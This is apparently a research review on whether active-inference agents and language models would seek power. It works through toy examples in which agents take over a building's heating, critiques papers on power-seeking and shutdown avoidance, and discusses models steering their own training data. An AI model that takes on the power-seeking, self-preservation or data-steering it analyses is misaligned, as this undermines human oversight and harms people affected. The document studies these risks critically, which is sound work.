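The agent's behavior also depended heavily on precision, which sets how reliably it chooses its best plan. At a precision of 0.5, the agent lived for 539 steps on average. Up to a precision of 1, it visited both sources in at least 80% of its lives and typically covered 22 or 23 of the 25 squares. At 2.5, it reached the second source in 5% of its lives. At 10, it spent 99.8% of its time on a single source and lived for 4,883 steps on average.

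The occupancy agent lived about as long as the active-inference agent with a precision of 0.8, and its choices were about as variable, but the two agents used the grid differently.

| | Occupancy | Active inference, precision 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Trips between sources per 1,000 steps | 13.3 | 3.8 |
| Time spent standing on a source | 26% | 41% |
| Time spent two or more steps from a source | 42% | 22% |

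The active-inference agent traveled between the food sources less often than the occupancy agent at every precision the researchers tried. Moreno-Bote helped develop the occupancy principle, which is well suited to a small grid with nothing to see except two food sources. The researchers expect that an active-inference agent would explore more widely in a world with more to discover.

Mylonas and Moreno-Bote also chose the penalty for dying. A preference of one in a million for having no energy implies a penalty of about 1,382. They used 100 instead, which corresponds to a preference of 0.37, because the agent then both survived and explored. At 1,382 it lived much longer but used a much smaller part of the grid. The dark-room problem returned when the penalty was 0 and the precision was below about 2.5. The agent then scored being nearly dead as better than being well fed, because every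 step of life added some risk and ambiguity to its score, and dying stopped this without adding a penalty.

### How much control is enough

An active-inference agent with no preferences will also roam if it has something to learn. In *Sophisticated Inference*, a simulated rat with no preference about where to be entered an unfamiliar maze of 64 squares, some of which might give it a mild shock. In 64 moves it visited nearly every square, because each visit taught it whether that square was safe. When the researchers removed the reward for learning, the rat returned to its starting square after one move and stayed there for the rest of the run.

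In the mathematics and simulations so far, an active-inference agent seeks control only when its preferences are at risk or when it needs control to learn, not for its own sake. A designer could make the agent value control itself, for instance by giving a high preferred probability to having many options. Wilson and colleagues suggest a narrower change, which would count only control over the observations that the agent has preferences about.

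The agent's preference distribution limits how much control it seeks. Suppose an agent's preferences assign a probability of 0.99 to being warm and 0.01 to being cold. It can install stoves that each fail independently 10% of the time, and one working stove is enough to keep it warm. The table compares the agent's risk with its empowerment over the temperature when it can light either all the stoves or none.

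| Stoves | Chance of warmth when lit | Risk (nats, lower is better) | Empowerment (nats, higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.144 | 0.529 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.665 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.007 | 0.689 |

The active-inference agent stops at two stoves. A third would slightly raise its risk, because the agent tries to match its preferred distribution and would then be warm more often than it prefers. An agent that maximized empowerment would keep adding stoves forever, though each would increase its empowerment less than the last.

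If the designer had written 0.999999 instead of 0.99, the active-inference agent would want six stoves.

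## Whether agents without final goals would gather power, 2022 to 2026

An agent that wants six stoves also needs fuel, a roof over them and some assurance that nobody will take them. It would pursue these things as means to staying warm, even though its designer wrote none of them into its preference distribution.

The thesis of instrumental convergence holds that agents with very different final goals, the things they pursue for their own sake, would pursue many of the same means. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued for the thesis in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it its best-known form in 2012. Bostrom's list of common means includes survival, keeping one's goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. For example, a robot that fetches coffee and a robot that makes paperclips both have a reason to prevent anyone from switching them off, because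 neither can do its task while it is off.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) treats most of these means as forms of power, the ability to influence what happens. The thesis matters for AI safety because a very capable system might try to take power from people even if its designers gave it a harmless task.

The argument assumes that an agent has a final goal. Tarsney represents an agent's final goals by the value it gives to each possible outcome, and excludes agents that value all outcomes equally. Such a system in effect has no final goals, and he doubts that it counts as an agent. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, asks why an intelligent system must have desires, since a program might play chess or direct air traffic without wanting to. He then assumes for the sake of argument that such systems do have desires.

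Active inference explains behavior by expectations instead of rewards, so its agents seem to fall outside this argument. Whether they actually do depends on what one means by having no goals.

### What "goal-free" can mean

Engineers may call an agent goal-free if it receives no reward signal, as is the case for every standard active-inference agent. Sajid and colleagues explain that such an agent treats a reward as just another observation, and that how rewarding it is depends on the agent, not the environment. But the agent still has a preference distribution. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026) describes active inference as treating the symmetry between beliefs and preferences as part of what makes something an agent. *EcoNet* (2025), which applies active inference to household energy control, states that its agents choose actions that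 fulfill goals and reduce uncertainty.

An agent might also be goal-free in the sense that no designer wrote its preferences. *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning* (2021) describes an agent called Pepper that receives no reward in training or testing and learns its own preferences from experience. SMiRL, the program that learned Tetris by avoiding unfamiliar boards, is another example. Once these agents have learned a preference, they act on it as they would on one a designer had supplied.

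In the strictest sense, an agent without final goals has no preferences at all. Sajid and colleagues built such an agent for a game on a frozen lake, a grid of nine squares where one square held a Frisbee and another a hole. The agent scored 100 if it reached the Frisbee and nothing if it fell into the hole. An active-inference agent with preferences averaged 99.9 over 500 episodes. The agent without preferences averaged 50, because it could learn the Frisbee's location equally well by finding either the Frisbee or the hole. The researchers explain that once it knew the lake, it had little uncertainty left to resolve and would gradually lose any purposeful behavior.

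This agent has no preferences about what happens and chooses its plans by epistemic value alone, like the one Friston and colleagues considered in 2016. It still pursues learning for its own sake, so learning is its final goal by the definition above.

Another way to remove the designer's preferences is to replace them with the agent's own forecasts. In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Filan (2024) interviewed Kulveit, who co-founded a research group that studies systems of humans and AIs. Kulveit said that without added preferences, an active-inference system would explore a little to learn where its sensory inputs come from, then try to make its environment more predictable. This describes an agent like SMiRL, but not the agent on the frozen lake, which has no reason to make anything predictable.

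Like Friston, Kulveit thinks evolution fixed the basic preferences of animals. He guesses that it did so by connecting the brain's general prediction machinery to older systems that already regulated the body. DNA has too little room to specify a career, but it has room to specify food, a mate and a safe body temperature. A person then learns that she usually wears a jacket when it is 10 degrees outside, and this belief works as a goal when she goes out. Wearing the jacket is an instrumental goal, and the fixed expectation about body temperature serves as a final one.

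Agents in ordinary active inference have no reward signal, but they still have final goals under another name, so the instrumental convergence thesis applies to them as much as to any other agent.

### Three claims that the drives are built in

Some writers go further and argue that active inference itself produces the drives on Bostrom's list, whatever the agent prefers.

The broadest claim, from 2022, equates instrumental convergence with minimizing expected free energy over an open-ended future. Active inference does not specify how far ahead an agent should plan. An AI system might last indefinitely, so on this argument it should plan for an indefinite future. The total score of any plan would then be infinite, but the agent could still improve by learning to predict further ahead and to carry out its plans more reliably. Any such agent would therefore seek to survive and improve itself.

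The total is infinite only if the score of each step stays above zero. In a world without ambiguity, an agent whose observations exactly match its preferences scores zero at every step, so its total is zero and it has nothing to gain by improving itself.

The claim also relies on confusing an agent's whole objective with the means of achieving it. Expected free energy includes the agent's final goals, and two agents that both minimize it can pursue opposite goals. If an agent's preference distribution gave a probability of 0.99 to being switched off, the agent would switch itself off, and a longer horizon would strengthen its reason to do so. Animals do try to survive, but according to the theory their preferences already describe the conditions they need to live, so survival is close to a final goal for them.

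### Empowerment in a universal agent

*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025) starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computable environment that could have produced its experience, weighs them by probability, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it. A later variant, Self-AIXI, predicts its own future actions instead of planning exhaustively, and under suitable conditions it eventually performs as well as AIXI.

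Hayashi and Takahashi add a term to Self-AIXI's rule for choosing actions. The term measures how far the agent's predicted behavior is from the optimal policy, the best way of acting. They connect it to empowerment, the information that an agent's actions can carry about its later observations, through an estimate called variational empowerment:

variational empowerment = empowerment − divergence of predicted behavior from the optimal policy

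As the agent learns, the divergence shrinks to zero and variational empowerment rises. The paper concludes that a universal agent maximizes empowerment and would seek power even if power brought no extra reward.

This conclusion does not follow. When the divergence reaches zero, the estimate equals the agent's true empowerment in its present situation, but the agent does not necessarily move to a situation where its true empowerment is higher. Suppose the largest reward lies in a sealed room where nothing the agent does makes any difference. The optimal policy is to go in. Once an agent that has learned this policy is inside, its divergence is zero and its variational empowerment is also zero, the highest value possible in that room.

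The added term has other problems. Hayashi and Takahashi say that the original Self-AIXI is the case where the term has zero weight, so the term is their own generalization. They make the weight positive in the main text but negative in part of the appendix. If the optimal policy takes some action 90% of the time and the agent expects to take it 30% of the time, a positive weight lowers that action's score, which would steer the agent away from optimal behavior.

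Hayashi and Takahashi give a stronger example. An agent can enter either of two regions with the same immediate reward, but one region allows many more actions. An agent that cares only about immediate reward is indifferent, while one that seeks empowerment enters the region with more options. The example is correct, but the agent that chooses more options does so because someone has already given it a preference for empowerment.

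### Six goals in a table

In *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, Kapelko (2026) defines an agent as a system that balances curiosity and empowerment, so a preference for empowerment is explicitly part of the definition. Kapelko then checks whether the two can account for six instrumental goals.

| Instrumental goal | Kapelko's explanation |
|---|---|
| Freedom from interference | Empowerment |
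| Acquiring resources | Empowerment |
| Improving oneself | Either one alone |
| Perfecting technology | Either one alone |
| Not fooling oneself with counterfeit rewards | Either one alone |
| Survival | Both together |

Kapelko found no instrumental goal that fell outside the scheme, and presents this as a sign of some consistency between active inference and instrumental convergence. But expected free energy contains no general term for empowerment, and Kapelko adds one because living things seem to want control. The table therefore shows that an agent built to seek control would seek resources and independence, not that active inference produces such an agent.

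The sorting of the six goals is also too easy. "Power" alone would cover them about as well, since Tarsney already treats survival, resources and self-improvement as ways of having more power. Kapelko concedes that the definition of agency has a rather weak formal basis and that nobody has a precise list of instrumental goals.

The formula has a sign problem too. Kapelko writes agency as a quantity that the system minimizes:

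A = α · curiosity + β · empowerment + γ · other inner objectives

Curiosity here is the agent's prediction error. With positive weights, and ignoring the inner objectives, the formula is lowest for an agent in the dark room, a sealed room with a blank wall where prediction error and empowerment are both zero. Kapelko clearly intends the opposite, and negative weights on the first two terms would fix the formula.

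None of these claims shows that active inference inherently includes a drive for power. Whether an agent gathers power depends on what it prefers and how useful power would be to it.

### The boiler and the building

Suppose an agent lives in an apartment, cares only about whether it is comfortable, and incurs no penalty for taking control of the heating. It always knows whether it is comfortable, so its score has no ambiguity and consists entirely of risk. If it leaves the heating alone, it will be comfortable 70% of the time. If it takes over its own boiler, it will be comfortable 90% of the time. If it takes over the heating of the whole building, including the neighbors' apartments, it will be comfortable 99% of the time.

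The table gives the score of each choice in nats for five agents. Lower is better.

| Agent | No control | Boiler | Whole building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers comfort with probability 0.9 | 0.154 | 0 | 0.071 |
| Prefers comfort with probability 0.9999 | 2.152 | 0.596 | 0.036 |
| Prefers comfort with probability 0.9, but counts only the expected log preference | 0.765 | 0.325 | 0.127 |
| Has no preferences | 0.082 | 0.368 | 0.637 |
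| Prefers the 70% comfort it is used to | 0 | 0.116 | 0.309 |

The agent with a preference of 0.9 stops at the boiler because taking anything more would make it comfortable more often than it prefers, which is also why the earlier agent stopped at two stoves. The agent with a preference of 0.9999 takes the building, and would take the street too if that made its comfort more certain.

The agent in the third row has the same preferences as the one in the first, but it minimizes the average surprise of its outcomes under those preferences. A reward-maximizing agent would do the same if its reward were the log preference. Risk equals this average surprise minus the entropy of the outcomes, so with no control it is 0.765 − 0.611 = 0.154. Without the entropy term, more comfort is always better, so the agent always gains from more control.

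The agent with no preferences does not seek control of the boiler. When the heating is unreliable, each look at the thermometer gives the agent new information, and controlling the heating would remove that source of information. The agent used to 70% comfort also leaves the boiler alone, because any improvement would be a change. An agent without designer-written preferences can therefore seek control less than an ordinary agent does.

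The agent stops at the boiler partly because of how the example describes the building. Suppose controlling the whole building also allowed the agent to turn the heating off. It could then leave the heating alone 31% of the time and be comfortable exactly 90% of the time. This would score zero, the same as controlling only the boiler. A modest preference removes the agent's reason to want more power, but does not make it avoid power.

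An agent that draws its plans at random also takes the building fairly often, because the scores in the first row are close. At a precision of 1, it takes the building 33% of the time, the boiler 36% and neither 31%. At a precision of 100, it takes the boiler more than 99% of the time.

### Longer plans, disturbances and costs

If the agent's preferences apply separately to each day, planning further ahead multiplies the differences in the table but doesn't change their order. For example, the agent with a preference of 0.9 prefers the boiler whether it plans for one day or a thousand.

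The designer might instead write a preference about the whole period. Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 0.9 to being comfortable on every one of the next 100 days, and that each day is independent of the others. The chance of 100 comfortable days is less than one in 30,000 with the boiler and 37% with the building. The building has the lower score, 0.84 against 2.30, so the agent chooses it. A preference that looks modest can be very strict if it covers a long period, and to match this one the agent would need a 99.9% chance of being comfortable each day.

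Disturbances also push the agent toward more control. If a neighbor keeps interfering with the boiler, its reliability falls. At 80% reliability, the boiler still scores better than the building (0.044 against 0.071, where lower is better). Below about 77%, the building scores better even for the agent with a preference of 0.9, so that agent takes over the neighbor's heating as well. The machines that learned to stop particles and shoot monsters were in a similar position, because their surroundings constantly disturbed them.

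A longer horizon does make the agent more inclined to take control when doing so carries a one-time penalty, because the penalty is spread over more days of benefit. Suppose that taking over the building means a quarrel with the landlord, which adds 2 nats to the score once because the agent's preferences make quarrels improbable. For the agent with a preference of 0.9999, the building is better than the boiler by 0.560 nats a day, so the quarrel is worth it for a plan of four days but not for a plan of three.

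The attempt might also fail. Suppose the agent ends up comfortable only half the time if the other tenants resist. Even the strict agent then tries to control the building only if its chance of success is at least 82%. At even odds, trying to control the building scores 1.781, and the boiler scores 0.596.

These calculations are the strongest support for the claim about open-ended futures. An agent with strict preferences, a long horizon, frequent disturbances and control that takes little effort would gather a lot of power. Strict preferences are not far-fetched, since Mylonas and Moreno-Bote considered a preferred probability of one in a million for running out of energy.

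### Power as a means to knowledge

An agent with no preferences may still need control in order to learn. Suppose the building has a locked box, and the agent considers eight possibilities for its contents equally likely. Opening the box would give the agent ln 8, or 2.079, nats of information. The landlord has the key, so the agent must spend one step taking it, which teaches the agent nothing, and a second step opening the box. If the agent instead spent both steps watching the unreliable heating, it would gain 0.611 nats per step, or 1.222 in total. It therefore takes the key and opens the box.

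After that, the agent has no use for the key. On the frozen lake, an agent of this kind quickly ran out of things to learn. In a larger world it would take much longer, and the agent would have reasons to acquire instruments, electricity and computing power, and to keep itself running. Hayashi and Takahashi warn that even an AI scientist that pursued truth purely out of curiosity could be dangerous. The ordinary argument for instrumental convergence supports this warning, because learning is that agent's final goal, but their proof does not establish it.

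### What a claim of convergence has to show

Power may not be worth pursuing even when it would help an agent. Gallow points out that a billion dollars would help him with many of his aims, but he is not trying to become a billionaire, since he would rather keep the time it would take. The landlord's quarrel is the same kind of drawback.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, divides the instrumental convergence thesis into three claims, from weakest to strongest. The first is that certain things, such as power, would raise the chance of achieving many different goals. The second is that many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. The third is that they would pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose power, with catastrophic results. Thorstad argues that the case for AI catastrophe needs the third claim and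 that the leading arguments don't establish it. He would find money useful, for example, but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

The boiler example supports the claim that power is often useful, and it shows that some agents would pursue it. The strict agent takes over its neighbors' heating because the designer gave it no preference about the neighbors. It would take over a city only if its comfort depended on the city and seizing it were easy enough.

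Several researchers have tried to prove general results. The best known paper, *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), defines power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals, and measures it by how well an agent could do, on average, across many possible reward functions. Suppose an agent can either let itself be shut down, a single state it can never leave, or enter a room with three states and stay in whichever it likes best. If the four rewards are random and independent, the best of the four lies in the room three times out of four, so most such agents avoid shutdown.

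Thorstad replies with a thought experiment called Dreamland, in which the designers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland has nine states and the room has three, the best state is in Dreamland three times out of four, so most agents should go there. If so, the danger has an easy fix. If a sophisticated agent would instead notice that all the states in Dreamland are effectively the same, then counting states was never a good guide to its behavior. The agent with the lamp raised the same problem, since its behavior depended on whether the designer counted seeing the food as one observation or two.

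Thorstad also objects to the idea that an agent's rewards might as well be random. For example, he values helping an old lady across the street and disvalues robbing her. Someone can swap these values on paper, but that doesn't show he could easily have ended up with the opposite ones. What an agent values depends on how it was trained, which Turner and colleagues do not model. He adds that power as they define it is compatible with benevolent aims, since an agent that wanted to save the whales would also do better with more options.

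Gallow supposes that a superintelligent agent's desires are random and asks what it would probably do. He finds that the agent tends to favor actions that leave less to chance, actions that allow more choices later, and actions that keep its desires as they are. He finds no general bias toward acquiring resources, improving technology or surviving. For example, if an agent may play Russian roulette again each time it survives, playing offers more possible later choices than stopping, so an agent with random desires is more likely to play.

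The bias against chance sounds like surprise minimization, but it need not lead an agent to seek power. Gallow notes that an agent that enhances its own mind may not know what it will choose afterwards, which leaves more to chance.

### How much power is enough

Tarsney makes the most careful positive case. He describes a situation by the lotteries, or probability distributions over outcomes, that it makes available. An agent has more power if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries. Tarsney then asks how likely an expected utility maximizer with unknown goals is to choose the situation that gives it more power.

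If one situation offers everything another does and something extra, a random agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the first situation extends the range of lotteries in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it. Survival fits this pattern fairly well, because a living agent can usually do nothing and get the same outcomes its death would bring about. Free information fits too, because an agent can always ignore it.

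The stronger result doesn't carry over to active inference. An agent that maximizes expected utility does better whenever it can shift a little more probability from a worse outcome to a better one, so a wider range always helps. An active-inference agent that sees everything aims at one particular distribution. As long as that distribution is out of reach, extending the agent's range in every direction lowers its risk. Once the agent can reach it, further power doesn't help. In the boiler example, the range of possible comfort reaches 0.9 when the agent has the boiler. The agent then gains nothing from more control, even from absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty.

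Even for agents that maximize expected utility, Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of situations and still predict what a random agent would do. Suppose there are four outcomes. In one situation, the agent can rule out any one outcome and leave the other three equally likely. In the other, it can raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2 and leave the rest at 1/6 each. Which situation is better depends on what the agent wants. An agent that is content with three of the four outcomes prefers to rule out the fourth, which gives it an expected utility of 1 instead of 5/6. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers to raise its probability, which gives it an expected utility of 1/2 instead of 1/3.

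Tarsney thinks the instrumental convergence thesis becomes more predictive when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, which would suit almost any final goal. Seeking such power would be less tempting if the agent already expected to do very well or if the attempt had serious downsides. In a world with many powerful actors, he adds, the thesis may be of little use in predicting what an agent will do. One agent's power also need not reduce another's. If a group of friends would happily order whatever pizza any one of them suggested, each has complete power over the pizza. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't defer to one another, as with the agent and its neighbors if they like their apartments at different temperatures.

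### AI systems said to have no goals

*Against Coercion* (2026) reports that the mainstream approach to alignment treats large language models as tools without goals, values or interests. The paper argues that a sufficiently sophisticated system could still come to value its own continued existence. Training might produce a system that pursues some objective, and self-preservation would then arise as a means to that objective. Instructing the system to regard itself as a passive tool would only add a rule for it to interpret, without removing the objective.

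The argument is right about the instructions, since describing a system doesn't change what it is disposed to do. But it works only if training has produced an objective. Instrumental convergence can't supply one, because it is a thesis about what follows from already having a final goal. Thorstad makes the related point that the case for power-seeking needs substantive assumptions about how a system learns and what it was trained on.

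The description "no goals" is therefore too vague to establish whether a system would seek power. If it means that the system receives no reward while running, the system might or might not seek power. If it means that nobody wrote down the system's preferences, the system may still have learned some, and researchers would have to find them by studying its behavior. They could disturb a condition and see whether the system restores it, then offer the system more control than it needs to do so and see whether it accepts. If the description means that the system has no preferences about outcomes at all, whether it seeks power still depends on whether it seeks information for its own sake and how much it has left to learn.

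A designer who wants an agent to stop at the boiler can give it modest preferences that apply one day at a time and are easy to satisfy. This works only if the finished system tries to match those preferences. If engineers instead use the logarithm of the same preferences as a reward and train a system to maximize its expected value, they get the agent in the third row of the table, which takes over the building.

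## Language models as surprise minimizers, 2023 to 2026

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a large language model, developers adjust the model to give a higher probability to each next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. This reduces the model's average surprise at the text. Nobody writes a preference distribution for the model beforehand.

In active inference, an agent can lower its surprise by changing its model or by changing the world. Pretraining changes the model, but it is less clear whether it also gives the model any reason to make text, or the world people write about, easier to predict.

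### Outputs as actions

Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) argue in *Predictive Minds* that language models can be understood as surprise minimizers. They compare pretraining to the perception of someone who only overhears conversations, with the speakers, the year and the setting changing without warning every few minutes. They think this explains why language models make things up, since a fantasy world looks as real as the news to a system with so little context.

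They then treat everything the model writes for its users as an action. Its text appears on web pages, people carry out plans it suggests, other software runs on its output, and users pick up its ideas. Some of these effects end up in the text used to train later models.

In 2023 this loop was mostly open, because developers trained a new generation only about once a year and the effects of the old one hardly reached the training data. Kulveit and colleagues foresaw three ways of closing it, from the loosest to the tightest:

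- Developers train the next model on web text that includes the old model's published output.
- Developers fine-tune later versions of a model on its conversations with users.
- The model learns online, which means that its own outputs and users' responses update it continuously.

"Predictive Minds: LLMs As Atypical Active Inference Agents" (2023) expected companies to tighten the feedback loop between a model's actions and its perception of their effects. The expected motive was commercial, since a model that learns quickly from new information is more useful. The paper predicted that models would then become more aware of themselves and develop a drive to change the world to fit their predictions, even if nobody intended it.

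In his interview with Filan, Kulveit illustrated the point about self-awareness with a person who sees a large building only through hundreds of security cameras. The easiest way for her to find herself on the screens is to wave a hand. Even the slow loop of 2023 seemed to have a similar effect. The web contained many conversations with ChatGPT, and models from other companies often identified themselves as ChatGPT.

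*Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, a companion essay based mostly on Kulveit's ideas, is written for people who think of language models as simulators, which imitate the processes that produce text but do not act on the world. It gives an example of how a model might change its own data. Suppose some computation inside a model produces a very good explanation of a formula, and many users learn the explanation and repeat it in papers and blogs. When developers train the next model on this text, training reinforces the same computation.

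The essay describes a system of feedback loops that change both the model and the world so that they match more closely. Despite its title, it denies that the model would want anything, and it labels its forecast about closed loops as speculative.

### Why fixed text gives no reason to steer

The main objection is that pretraining uses text that already exists. *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, a 2023 essay, calls such training "consequence-blind" because the model's predictions cannot change the text it has to predict.

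*Steering behaviour testing for non myopia in language models* proposes a test for whether a model steers toward text that is easy to predict. Suppose the word "this" occurs in 10,000 passages, and in one of them it is followed by a rare symbol and then a long run of the letter *a*, which is very easy to predict. A model that steered toward easy text would produce the rare symbol after "this" far more often than once in 10,000 times.

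During training, raising the symbol's probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2 would reduce the model's loss by 8.5 nats on the one passage that contains the symbol and increase it by 0.693 nats on each of the other 9,999, a net increase of about 6,900 nats. The model would gain nothing from the run of *a*'s, because the run appears in only one passage whatever the model predicts.

A model can still look ahead. It has to anticipate the word "orangutan" to predict whether "a" or "an" comes next, and training also shapes its early computations to help with later tokens. Looking ahead helps it predict the text it is given, but training does not reward it for making that text simpler.

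Consequence-blindness would remove most of a predictor's reasons to seek power as a means to something else, but the model could still imitate the many power-seeking people in its training text. The essay also concedes that the argument partly fails once developers train on text that earlier models wrote or influenced. It calls the effect of this unclear, though research on predictions that alter their own targets makes it clearer.

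### Predictions that change what they predict

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible, because people would react to any authoritative forecast and so invalidate it. In the 1950s Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon answered that a published forecast can still come true if the outcome varies smoothly with the forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, survey the problem in machine learning. When a video site predicts that a visitor will like a video, it displays the video prominently, which tends to make the prediction come true. A forecast of light traffic tends to be wrong because drivers switch to the empty road. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the general phenomenon as a shift in the data in response to a model's deployment.

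Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split a new model's loss after deployment into two parts:

loss after deployment = loss on current data + change in loss because the model changes the data

They call reducing the first part "learning" and reducing the second part "steering." Kulveit and colleagues' prediction is about steering, so it matters whether retraining rewards learning or steering.

Suppose people close their emails with either "Best" or "Regards", and a model suggests closings. Without suggestions, they would write "Best" 30% of the time. If the model gives "Best" a probability of *q*, they write it with probability 0.3 + 0.5*q*. The figures are invented.

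| Stage | Model's probability for "Best" | How often people write it | Average surprise (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on old emails, not yet released | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.611 |
| Released | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.738 |
| Retrained once on new emails | 0.45 | 0.525 | 0.703 |
| Retrained many times | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.673 |
| A model that steers as well as possible | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.638 |

Retraining doubles the use of "Best", so the world moves toward the model, as Kulveit and colleagues predicted. But people's emails end up harder to predict than before the model existed. Friston's division of average surprise into entropy and divergence explains why. Retraining removes the divergence between the model and the emails, and affects the entropy only by accident. A dark room attracts an agent because its entropy is low, but retraining doesn't select for low entropy.

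The steering model does better by exaggerating. It predicts "Best" 82% of the time, which leads people to write it 71% of the time and makes their writing more uniform. Its prediction is still too high, so retraining it on the new emails would bring it back toward 60%. Retraining therefore tends to undo steering. It ends at a "performatively stable" model, which is the best one for the data it has produced, although another model might do better by producing different data.

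Updating the model more often does not by itself change this. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe proofs that training converges to the same kind of stable point even if the developer deploys the model after every small update, as long as the model's influence on the data is weak enough. Online learning would therefore let the model's outputs affect its training sooner, without necessarily rewarding the model for its later effects.

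Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, extends the analysis to strong influence. In the simplest case,

next prediction = (stable signal + β · current prediction) / (1 + δ)

The stable signal is the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model, β is the strength of the model's influence, and δ is a penalty the developer sets on large predictions. In the email example, the stable signal is 0.3, β is 0.5 and δ is 0, so retraining settles at 0.3/0.5, or 0.60. If β were 1 or more, retraining would settle only with a large enough penalty.

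Hardt applies the same reasoning to language models trained on a mixture of real and generated text. If a tenth of the text is real in every round and the previous model wrote the rest, the first model's influence shrinks by 10% per round and falls below 10% of its original level after 22 rounds. Some researchers had worried that models trained on their own output would collapse. In the theory, a steady supply of human writing prevents this and limits how much a model's habits can spread through later models.

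### Learners that shift their own data

Steering can still enter through the way developers choose models. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) designed a simple test for this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. A program predicts two random numbers, both zero on average, and its loss is the squared error. Without steering, the best prediction is zero for both. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other stops varying at the next step.

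If both numbers have a variance of 1, honest predictions give a total squared error of 2 per step on average. Steering by always predicting slightly more than 0.5 lowers this to about 1.25, because it adds 0.25 to the error on one number but later removes 1 from the error on the other.

Ordinary gradient training passed the test, because each update reduces the error on the present step, which pulls the prediction back to zero. The researchers then added population-based training, in which many copies of the program learn in parallel and copies of the best fifth regularly replace the worst fifth. With large populations, the programs often learned to steer, because a copy that happened to predict more than 0.5 had easier numbers to predict, so it scored better and was copied more often.

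In another test, a program played a prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. Cooperating lost it half a point immediately and earned it a full point at the next step. The researchers set the learning algorithm to count only the present reward, so it should have defected. A standard reinforcement-learning method cooperated 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs, even without a population. It usually repeated its last action, so when it cooperated, it tended to also receive the point for having cooperated the step before, and it credited that point to its current action.

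Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site whose program predicted which articles users would click. Readers became more interested in whatever the site showed them, and those who disliked the top article used the site less. Population-based training made the program more accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further. The extra change appeared only in programs that were more than 60% accurate. Moving the programs between copies of the environment, so that none benefited from its own influence, largely prevented steering in the simple tests but not on the news site.

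A language-model company could recreate these conditions by testing several models on the public and keeping the one that best predicts what its users write next. This would select for influence on users as well as knowledge of them. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) lists other ways steering could arise without anyone training for it. A model might learn to search among possible predictions for the one with the best expected score. A model trained only on historical data might also generalize badly once it recognizes that its predictions affect the outcome.

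The drive that Kulveit and colleagues predicted is therefore possible, but it requires more than prediction and a closed loop. The model must also receive credit for the effects of its outputs on later data. The programs that learned to play Tetris by avoiding surprise received this credit from the start, because their designers rewarded them for low surprise over a whole episode.

### Feedback in real models

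Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied part of the loop in language models in *Alignment Pretraining*, which tested whether text about AI affects how a model behaves. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of synthetic text about AI systems that behaved well or badly. Adding documents about misbehaving AI made the models noticeably worse, while adding ones about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

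This supports the part of the loop in which published text shapes the next model. A model trained on many descriptions of AI takes on some of the traits they describe. But the researchers supplied the documents, so the models could not influence their own training data.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, studied the whole circuit between a model and its users. In their mathematical model, an AI adviser learns from people's opinions and reports a summary back to them. People treat the summary as independent evidence, although it already contains their own views, so they count those views twice. The group becomes confident in a false belief if

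number of users × the AI's trust in each user × each user's trust in the AI > 1

With 100 users, it is enough for both kinds of trust to be slightly above 0.1, where 1 means trusting the other's reports as much as one's own.

Qiu and colleagues then used a small commercial language model to simulate 100 people and an adviser. On one topic, the simulated people started in two camps and held nearly the same opinion after 200 rounds. In real ChatGPT conversations, the researchers found that the range of concepts in users' messages dropped after new GPT versions were released and stayed lower, though in some cases it rose over time. Changes in who used ChatGPT, or what they used it for, might also explain some of the drops.

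The simulated people became easier to predict, but only because they and the adviser deferred to one another. The adviser did not benefit from their agreement. None of these experiments tests whether a model acts to make the world more predictable.

*Testing for consequence blindness in LLMs using the HI ADS*, a 2023 proposal, comes closer. It suggests fine-tuning a language model on the prisoner's dilemma described above while rewarding only the present step. Under the proposal, if the model cooperated with its future self anyway, that would be fairly strong evidence of danger. But a language model might also cooperate because its training data describes people who do. It might even recognize the test, since that data probably includes the original paper.

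### Prediction and reward

By 2026, developers trained language models first to predict text and then with rewards for completing tasks, and the models worked as agents that wrote and ran programs. A coding agent that edits files until every test passes is changing the world, and in active inference terms, one could say it makes its prediction of passing tests come true. But the reward already explains this behavior, whether or not the agent finds passing tests unsurprising.

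Researchers could separate the two explanations by offering an agent two routes with the same reward and chance of success, one with more predictable side effects. A drive to reduce prediction error would favor the predictable route, while reward alone gives the agent no reason to prefer either. The chances of success must be equal because an agent trained on rewards also has good reason to avoid surprises that might make it fail.

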